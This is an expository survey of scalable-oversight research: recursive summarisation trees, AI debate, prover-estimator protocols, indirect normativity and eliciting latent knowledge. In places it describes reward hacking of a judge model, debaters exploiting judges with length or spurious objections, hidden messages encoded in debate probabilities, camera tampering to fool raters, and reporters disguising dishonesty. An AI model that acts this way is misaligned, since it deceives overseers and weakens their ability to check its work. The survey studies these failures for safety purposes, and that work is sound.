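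The helpers have to cover every aspect that matters. If none of them assesses a particular aspect, the new agent may push it in an arbitrary direction. The suggested remedy is for one agent to propose a list of aspects and another to look for omissions. It is unclear whether the helpers' mistakes grow from one stage to the next or training can dampen them.

### Ten levels for ten billion lives

Suppose someone writes a report on each inhabitant's year in World A, and judges combine the reports ten at a time. The first round of combining leaves a billion reports, the second leaves 100 million, and the tenth produces a single verdict. Writing and combining the reports takes 10¹⁰ + 10⁹ + … + 10 + 1 tasks, or about 11.1 billion. The judge at the top reads ten reports, each covering a billion lives.

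At ten minutes a task, the tree would occupy more than 900,000 people full-time for a year, and World B would need its own tree. Decomposition takes so much work because it has to cover every branch. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) calls it a breadth-first search for this reason, whereas debate between AI systems follows one branch down.

A model can do most of this work, because the tasks are so alike. Above the lowest level, each task consists of reading ten reports and writing one. People can do or grade a few thousand tasks and train the model on them.

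They also have to check the model's work. The top four levels contain only 1,111 of the 11.1 billion tasks, so a sample drawn evenly from all of them would almost never include one from those levels, although each affects the verdict on at least ten million lives. People could check all 1,111 in less than 200 hours and take random samples from each lower level. But as with the 3,000 pairs of villages, if they found no mistakes in 3,000 tasks from the lowest level, there could still be almost ten million bad reports.

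Each of these checks compares a report only with the ten below it, so it won't reveal a fact that an earlier report left out. Suppose the police in one town torture a prisoner. The judge at the top learns of the torture only if ten successive reports mention it, from the one on the prisoner's life to one that covers a billion people. If each report independently keeps it with a probability of 0.9, the judge learns of it with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each report would have to keep it 99.5 per cent of the time. Combining 100 reports at once would shorten the chain to five reports and raise the 35 per cent to 59, but only if judges with ten times as much to read were no more likely to leave something out.

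Numbers lose less than stories do as they are passed up the tree. If everyone in the tree adds up the number of tortured prisoners, the exact total reaches the top however many levels there are. But someone must first decide to count them, which brings back the problem of choosing what a summary should mention. When a judge wants only average welfare, a random sample takes far less work. The tree is worth the extra work only if it can find rare harms, or facts about how people's lives fit together, that a sample would miss.

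### Summarising books from the bottom up

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition with real people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise whole books. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. Most books needed three rounds of combining.

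To train the model, people wrote some example summaries and then compared pairs of summaries the model had written. They didn't have to read the books, because each task showed them only a passage or a group of summaries. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and summarising it took over an hour more, which together was at least 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues eventually chose what to label by picking a level at random and then a task within it.

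To test the finished model, they took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it couldn't have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse.

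The experiment supports having people label only part of a tree. Models trained on just the first branch, which covered the opening of a book, summarised whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. More training on the full tree made the largest model worse, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

It also shows that a summary of a whole book can be wrong even when the local checks pass. The labellers judged each summary only against the text in front of them, so an accurate summary of an inaccurate summary could get the top rating. Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors building up from level to level. In one scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which was given only that passage, summarised it as a marriage proposal.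 One summary of Barack Obama's memoir didn't mention his presidency.

In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues tested the tree on 100 specific questions about books and film scripts. At every step, they told the model either to answer the question or to summarise whatever was relevant to it. By their own assessment, the final text correctly answered 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. A judge who suspects torture in World A would therefore do better to run the tree with that question than to rely on general reports, but would have to run the whole tree again for each new question.

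GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Current models can read an entire book at once, so these ratings are a poor guide to how well AI now summarises books. But a person still can't read accounts of ten billion lives, and a tree of judges for World A would face the same loss of context.

### Sharing sub-questions between people and AI

In more recent experiments, an AI does the splitting and people answer only some of the questions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) applied this to fact-checking. The AI divided a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each and rated the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. When its confidence was low, people gave the rating instead. On 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time. The combination reached 89.3 per cent when people worked without help and 91.3 per cent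 when they could see the evidence the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdicts and confidence as well made them rely on it too much.

That method depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues could test this on sentences that careful raters had labelled, but possible worlds have no such labels.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a wider range of questions. They used 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had been least confident. The model split each question into subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. People handled the subtasks that scored below 0.8, and the model then combined the answers. Compared with people working unaided, this method was more accurate by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on difficult exam questions and 10 on factual searches,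 although each gain is based on about 30 questions or fewer.

Accuracy did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split up what a conversation was about instead of whether somebody in it was being deceptive. The same could happen with World A if the AI divides the question into health, income and leisure. Judges could then answer many questions about those topics carefully without learning whether the inhabitants are free to leave.

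Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report results that are more worrying for a check in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They recruited 416 people to answer 3,957 questions from safety-related tasks, such as spotting unsafe plans and false statements. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit. The most common answer among three people was correct 64.5 per cent of the time with this help and 62.5 per cent without it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy was 21.8 per cent with help and 36.2 per cent without.

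A check on an AI's value estimates is useful only if the judge can disagree when the AI is wrong. At these rates, unaided judges would correct 362 of every 1,000 mistakes, while judges with Gemini's help would correct 218, despite being more accurate overall. This may be partly because Gemini left people little to answer. In one set of questions, about different cultures, it had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused the difference.

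Another option is to divide the work by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes this for tasks that don't split easily into smaller ones. It relies on complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, an epidemiologist could reject the claim that World A has eliminated infectious disease without having a view on anything else about that world. This is a good way to catch factual mistakes within one field, but no expert's field covers how much disease matters compared with liberty.

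### Can short answers add up to a judgement of the whole?

The main objection to decomposition is that some judgements about a whole can't be put together from short judgements about its parts. Suppose one company employs most workers in every town of World A and owns the local newspapers. It pays well and people like their jobs, so a judge who combines accounts of ten lives has no reason to name the company. Every report can be accurate and include whatever matters most locally, yet the judge at the top learns only that people are content at work. No single report contains the alarming fact that the company is the same everywhere.

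Wu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in novels. An author may drop small hints of growing love or resentment throughout a book, each too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form one of its main themes. They say that which tasks are suitable to decompose remains an open problem.

The judge at the top could uncover the company by asking who employs people in each region. The answers are short and easy to combine, so this judgement can be assembled from local ones, but only if somebody thinks to ask. There are too many possible connections to ask about them all. Ten billion people form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so asking one question about each pair would take more than four billion times as many tasks as the original tree.

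Christiano and colleagues expected doubts about whether real problems split cleanly. In their example, a person has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. Some assistants compare the costs, others look for groups of passengers that a design would serve badly, and the person weighs the answers. They argue that even an inefficient split is enough, as long as the sub-answers help somewhat. If ten assistants do 10 per cent better than one, the next model can learn from the improvement. The assistants can also work one after another, so a later question can depend on earlier answers.

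This is a good reply to anyone who thinks decomposition is useless for such judgements, but it doesn't show that repeated improvements lead to the right verdict. Suppose a judge ranks 60 per cent of pairs correctly without help, the first round of amplification adds 5 percentage points, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. Every round helps, but accuracy never gets above 70 per cent. A city can eventually check its planning by counting passengers, but with possible worlds nobody can measure where the improvement stops, or tell whether a round that changed the verdict made it better.

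*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says more exactly that splitting is useful as long as each sub-question is easier to judge correctly than the original. Some parts of a hard question will probably remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, and it is unknown whether the condition holds even for difficult research in AI alignment. For World A, one sub-question is how many years of life are worth giving up for a certain amount of liberty. A judge who found the whole comparison difficult may find this question nearly as hard.

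Splitting can also hide the purpose of the work from the judges. A judge asked only whether the residents of a valley could live elsewhere may answer honestly without knowing that the answer will support a plan to flood it. If nobody in the tree sees the whole plan, the judges' good intentions don't guarantee a good verdict. Christiano took such doubts seriously. His *Prize for probable problems* lists $5,000 for a discussion by Wei Dai that included the difficulty of learning corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) in small pieces.

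Christiano and colleagues also point out that the trained model doesn't have to reason as the tree does. The tree only supplies answers for training, so the model may learn to consider a problem as a whole, which could make it faster than the judges and less prone to losing context. But training rewards the model for matching the tree's answers. If those answers regularly omit the fact that one company holds power everywhere, training will treat any mention of it as a mistake. The model might still mention it if asked directly, but the judge would again have to think of the question.

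## Letting AI systems argue before the judge

In the tree of reports, somebody had to think to ask before the judge could learn that one company employs people in every town of World A. Debate gives the task of raising such facts to two AI systems that argue in front of the judge. Training rewards each of them for winning, so if the fact about the company would change the judge's mind, one of them can gain by bringing it up, even if no human would have thought to ask.

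Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules for debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to some limit, and the judge then chooses the winner based on who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

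"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of points for and against each place. If Alice changed her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument, and if both sides have chosen their best moves, the result is evidence about all the lines they didn't follow.

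### Ten steps to one life

Suppose the question is how many of World A's ten billion people suffer torture in a year. The true number is 3 million, but Alice says 2 million. She has to divide her figure among ten groups of a billion people each. Her ten figures add up to 2 million, so at least one must be too low. Bob points to one that is too low, and Alice has to divide it among ten groups of 100 million. After ten steps the group has one member, and the judge reads the report on that person's life to see who is right.

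The judge has checked ten sums and read one life, whereas the tree of reports took 11.1 billion tasks. If Alice had told the truth and divided her figures correctly, every figure Bob could point to would have been right, and he would have lost. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers, except that they halve the range each time. Halving would take 34 steps for ten billion people. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with decomposition because both reduce a hard question to pieces that a person can handle.

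Debate is also much better than random sampling at finding rare harms. A random sample of lives would probably miss a harm to 10,000 people, but Bob can lead the judge straight to a victim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a smaller example. When a conference schedule contains a conflict, an organiser who checks one of its J requirements at random may have only a 1/J chance of finding it. An opponent who knows where the conflict is can point to it.

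But the judge has to get every step right. Zhang and colleagues show that when a fallible person does the checking, each extra check catches more false claims but also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. If the judge handles each of ten steps correctly 95 per cent of the time, an honest Alice gets through all ten only 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent. A calculator can prevent these errors in arithmetic, but not in steps that are written in words. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

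### What optimal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer. A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n². PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Some PSPACE questions may need around 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

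Their theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal debate, with a polynomial number of statements, gives the right answer. Let H be the judge's rule, which takes a question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. Without any debate, the judge can answer only the questions that H(q) settles directly. If Alice may make one statement x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) return yes. This covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may reply with y, the answer is yes when

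∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or in words, when Alice has a statement that wins whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternations:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

By a standard result in complexity theory, every PSPACE question can be written in this form with a polynomial number of alternations. The answer is yes exactly when Alice can force a win, so two perfect players will lead the judge to the correct answer.

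Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The result, and the hope of applying it to people, depend on several assumptions:

- Both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power.
- Training can find that sort of play and stay near it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to one that starts lying again.
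- The judge applies a suitable rule without mistakes. With human judges, this becomes the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they say only experiments can settle.
- The debaters are about equally strong, and neither can gain except at the other's expense.
- Whatever a debater reveals from the data is genuine. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin never appears.

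The last assumption causes the most trouble for possible worlds. World A is a forecast, so an AI writes the reports on its inhabitants. If both debaters use the same forecast, Bob can show that Alice has misreported it, but not that the forecast is wrong. If each makes their own, they may disagree about whether a certain person suffers torture, with no record to check. They would have to use evidence from the actual world to argue about why one forecast is better. That may be a good debate, but it won't end with a fact as plain as what happened to one prisoner.

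Chance makes forecasts harder to debate. Irving and colleagues noted that their method of halving a disputed range can also check a simulation, but only one without randomness. Otherwise Alice could choose the random outcome at each step so that every event looks plausible while the whole sequence is extremely unlikely, like a coin landing heads a thousand times. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that handle random processes. The honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who may use exponentially many.

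In one such protocol, Alice states the probability of each event, and both debaters contribute to the random number that decides whether it happens, so neither can control the number alone. If Bob disputes one of Alice's probabilities, the judge tests it by drawing samples. The protocol requires that the process not be too sensitive to small errors in these probabilities. Even for a fairly insensitive process, with a sensitivity constant of 1, the formula in the proof requires at least about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. If the disputed event is a human judgement, each sample means asking a person. This sample count is too large to be a practical plan, although proofs like this often give numbers far larger than practice requires.

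### Seventy bits

Later theory deals with how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a circuit of s simple operations, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

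Suppose working out World A's value takes 10²⁰ operations. The judge would then need to read about 70 bits, which takes seven seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate of ten bits per second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a similar logarithmic limit holds for every question that efficient debate can decide. They also show that no judge can get by with reading much less. If a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ bits of the input. So when the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits.

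This is a strong reply to the objection that a world contains too much for anyone to read. But everyone has to know the circuit in advance, and for World A the circuit would be an exact procedure for computing the world's value from the facts about it. Anyone who had that procedure would already know how to define human values. Debate could then help verify that an AI had followed the procedure correctly.

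### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A debater with unlimited computing power can always find the mistake in a false argument, but real debaters sometimes can't. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified the obfuscated arguments problem. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it, the debater on the wrong side builds a long, complicated chain of argument for which the other debater has no short, simple rebuttal.

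Suppose Alice argues that World A will stay at peace, using a chain of 1,000 claims about treaties, harvests and elections. One of the claims is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob has good evidence from elsewhere that there will be a war. The rules require him to point to a faulty claim, so he has to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. If he picks any other, the judge checks a true claim and Alice wins.

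The judge can't side with Bob just because Bob is sure there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, and Alice, even if honest, could hardly defend all 1,000 claims. This problem doesn't arise in the torture count because Bob can look up the true figure for every group, so he can always find the mistake. It is much more likely to arise in a debate about how a society will develop over a century.

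Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply in 2025. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to say which of them is false. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

If Bob is the estimator, he can give each of Alice's claims a probability of 0.999. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 1,000 hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the judge has no reason to accept Alice's conclusion. To overturn these estimates, Alice would have to show which are wrong, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either, and this ignorance now counts against her.

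The method can also hurt an honest prover. If all 1,000 claims are true, Bob might still give each one a probability of 0.999, and Alice might be unable to prove that this is too low. The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, which roughly means that the conclusion must not depend on differences in probability too small for the debaters to establish. An honest debater has to find a stable argument, and some true conclusions about World A may not have one.

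### Experiments with judges who see only part of the data

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge was a network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, one side argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. The judge then chose the right side 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

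In these games, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could instead adapt the lie to the judge's mistakes during the game, the honest side won only 74.4 per cent of games with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. In most of the successful lies, the liar passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest one couldn't show a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. A debater who can show the judge only things that exist would have similar trouble proving that World A lacks a free press.

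Later studies replaced the image with a short story and questions about it. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges limited time with the story and found that debates of one or two turns didn't make them significantly more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, Michael's team explained the difference by noting that their judges couldn't read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when to end the debate.

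Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the benefit shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests some of it came from the debaters finding the relevant lines. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

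A judge of World A is in the same position as the judges in the hidden-story studies, because the debaters can see far more of the world than the judge can. These studies therefore support using debate to point out facts the judge would otherwise miss. However, the stories in the studies really existed, and the experimenters knew the right answers.

### Debate as a source of training labels

Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way to label answers for training. One AI wrote a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge, which saw the whole task, decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, known as consultancy, the AI that wrote the solution defended it without a critic.

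Debate improved the judge's labels in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at spotting errors and the judges did less checking of their own. One small model worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when it had one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a judge of World A would risk relying on the critic in the same way, having almost no way to work through the problem alone.

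Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate during training. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. Training on the judge's verdicts alone soon led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits its judge's mistakes, and the judge gave higher scores as the answers got worse.

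In the debate version, one model learned to play both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than without debate. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without debate and 77.3 for a model trained on the true answers. The gain was small, but it lasted as training continued, which matters more when nobody has the right answers, as with whole possible worlds, because nobody can tell when to stop training.

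But the result depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In early trials with no limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players. They acknowledge that short limits can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle point. They mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

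A weaker judge was easier to exploit in Kenton and colleagues' experiments too, although letting Alice answer Bob's criticism compensated for this. It is uncertain how well such remedies work as the gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system widens. Elasky and colleagues report that Joshua Engels and others compared four oversight games in 2025: debate, the party game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and wargames. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but in all four games success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger.

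### Human judges who start out wrong

Unlike these 2026 experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used human judges. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants said which statement in a pair they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

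Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single AI adviser assigned to defend one of the statements made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). Debate therefore corrected people who began with false beliefs, which is a difficult test. Even so, the judges were still wrong about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The statements also came from the researchers, and no outside experts had verified them.

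Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after reading the debate didn't help. Groups were right 63.0 per cent of the time before they talked and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain. The results still cast doubt on Irving and colleagues' suggestion to save human time by training an AI to judge debates, because an AI judge may not correct its mistakes where people do.

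### True statements that steer the judge

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, start from the fact that a debater can usually win in many ways, depending on which true claims it makes, how it frames them and how it orders them.

Suppose Alice is debating whether World B has more poverty than World A, and it does. She can prove this by citing any of millions of poor people in World B. If she always picks people who live under elected governments, every report is accurate and she deserves to win, but the judge may end up thinking worse of elections. If the next debate is about liberty, the judge will carry that impression into it.

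Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for debate with cross-examination. Alice reports probabilities, and Bob can challenge any that differ from the truth by more than an allowed margin. Within that margin, she can shade her reports to encode a hidden message without reducing her chance of winning. The information this gives the judge can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. At 0.01 bits a round, a hundred rounds could convey up to one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question that nobody debated. They suggest having Bob also look for persistent leanings across several rounds, which gives Alice less room to send a message but makes more work for the judge. Their proof covers how much information the transcript reveals, but not how much it would change human judges' minds.

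*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This doesn't by itself count against debate, because both sides would have the same skill. If skill helps the honest side more, as Akbir Khan's team found for questions about stories, better debaters lead to better verdicts. The danger is greatest where both debaters benefit from the same distortion. If judges respond more to a vividly described victim than to a statistic, both debaters will learn to describe victims vividly, and neither will have a reason to tell the judge to discount those descriptions.

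Showing the judge evidence without an AI's verdict may help, as Jain and colleagues found with fact-checkers. But that benefit disappeared as the fact-checkers gained practice, and a debater who picks the evidence can still steer the judge.

### How much a fact matters

In all these experiments, the dispute was about facts. A judge of whole worlds also has to decide how much each fact matters. In the earlier choice between 5 million people going blind and 20 million losing their hearing, debaters who accept the numbers can disagree only about how bad deafness is compared with blindness, and they can't settle that by narrowing it down to a single life and looking up the answer.

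Irving and colleagues recognised part of the problem. A debate explores one line of evidence, while many judgements require weighing several. They propose that one side summarise how the considerations combine and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine as simply as by addition, but may not work in general. The formal theory doesn't help with the weights either because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, formal models of debate let the procedure consult human judgement and treat the answer as correct by definition. So debate can show that an AI correctly applied the judge's weight for deafness, but not that the judge chose the right weight.

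The debaters can still make progress by pointing out inconsistencies. Suppose the judge says that deafness is 0.3 times as bad as blindness, but would also accept a 50 per cent risk of deafness to avoid a 10 per cent risk of blindness. The second answer implies that deafness is at most a fifth as bad. A debater can point this out, but the judge still has to decide which answer to give up, and an opponent may then find another comparison that pushes the other way. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, and they say debate isn't working if the opinion is still swinging at the end. This is a sensible test and would be especially valuable for questions about weights, but an opinion could also be stable because the judge is consistently biased.

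Debates about weights can also fail because they end at a single life, where the disagreement may be too small for the judge to settle. Suppose Worlds A and B both have a true average welfare of 0.64, but Alice claims 0.71 for World A. She can spread the exaggeration evenly by rating every life 0.07 too high. Bob can lead the judge down ten steps to any life he likes, but Alice's rating of that life will be only 0.07 higher than his. If the judge's own ratings of the same life vary by 0.1 from one day to the next, the judge can't tell who is right.

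Random sampling handles this case better. Averaging over 1,789 lives shrinks a day-to-day variation of 0.1 to about 0.002, so an exaggeration of 0.07 would be obvious. A judge could therefore use debate to look for hidden atrocities and a random sample to check the average, but neither would show whether the judge's ratings give the right weight to a year of torture.

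## Judging only the near future and passing the rest on

Some alignment researchers propose defining a world's value as whatever a person would conclude after thinking about it for as long as necessary. The AI has to estimate that conclusion, so today's judge isn't asked how much weight a year of torture deserves.

### Centuries of thought

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) makes the idea precise by combining a mathematical model of one human brain with a simulated environment in which that person has powerful tools and can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is the utility function the person settles on.

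*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is an exact definition even though n is very hard to compute. Similarly, the AI could try to estimate the person's conclusion without running the whole simulation. If the person would score World A at 0.70 and World B at 0.66, those scores are correct by definition, and AI estimates of 0.71 and 0.64 would be good. But people can't run the simulation either, so they can't test the estimates.

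Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay by Christiano, points out that a future may span billions of years, so judging it "upon reflection" must mean an extreme amount of reflection. A thousand years of thought is only about twelve eighty-year lifetimes, while following everyone in World A through a single year would take 125 million such lifetimes. The simulated person would therefore still depend on summaries, samples and assistants, though with much more time to test them.

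The conclusion might also depend on details of the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulation. But people's sympathy for the hungry may depend on being able to go hungry themselves. Over hundreds of simulated years, a choice like this could change the result, so engineers would be making ethical decisions that looked like technical ones. The person's views might eventually settle whatever the engineers chose, but nobody knows whether they would.

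Readers of the 2012 proposal raised the problem that the simulated person might try to predict the AI's behaviour. The AI could then choose its behaviour so that this prediction leads the person to an easily achieved goal. One answer is that the AI has no such influence if the person ignores it, but then the person also could not consider what a real AI would do with their conclusion.

Christiano later preferred a version that relies on real people who carry on with their lives while an AI protects them. He gave two reasons. Even a powerful AI might be unable to reason about a definition as abstract as the one in the earlier version. The simulated person in that version might also reach bad conclusions because they would live in conditions unlike any real person's.

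### Asking what happened to the diamond

This only works if the AI truthfully answers simple questions about possible futures. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to do that. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but doesn't report.

Their main example is an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence with the highest-rated video. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow have taken the tampering into account. If people could ask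 whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

The obvious method is to add to the model a "reporter" that answers questions using the model's internal calculations, and to train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator reports what the model has computed, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They agree whenever people are right, which includes all the training cases, and disagree when the camera misleads people.

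Christiano and colleagues look for signs that would reveal a human simulator. Suppose a harmless-looking action has a 49 per cent chance of tampering with the camera and a 1 per cent chance of really saving the diamond. A person who doesn't understand the action puts both chances at 1 per cent, so when the diamond looks safe, they conclude that one or the other happened, with equal probability. The diamond looks safe about half the time, so a human simulator will report tampering in about 25 per cent of cases, a rescue in another 25 per cent, and almost never both. If the two were independent, both would occur in about 6 per cent of cases. Training could penalise this pattern, but a dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers to hide it. Christiano and colleagues found similar ways for a reporter to evade the other methods they worked out in detail, though they thought some less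 developed ideas were promising.

Researchers have since tried to extract hidden information from actual language models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests techniques for doing this on models trained to keep a secret. With the black-box techniques, an auditor can only choose the model's input and read its output. The auditor may try to trick the model into revealing the secret, or have it write the user's side of a conversation, where it may reveal more than in its usual role. White-box techniques also examine the model's internal activity. They would be closer to reading what the vault's predictor has worked out, but outside auditors who test models before release generally have only black-box access.

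This is progress because researchers know the secret and so can now score an elicitation method instead of only imagining how it might fail. A judge asking about World A wouldn't know whether there was a secret to find. If the method missed one, the judge would see the same result as if the model were honest and had nothing to hide.

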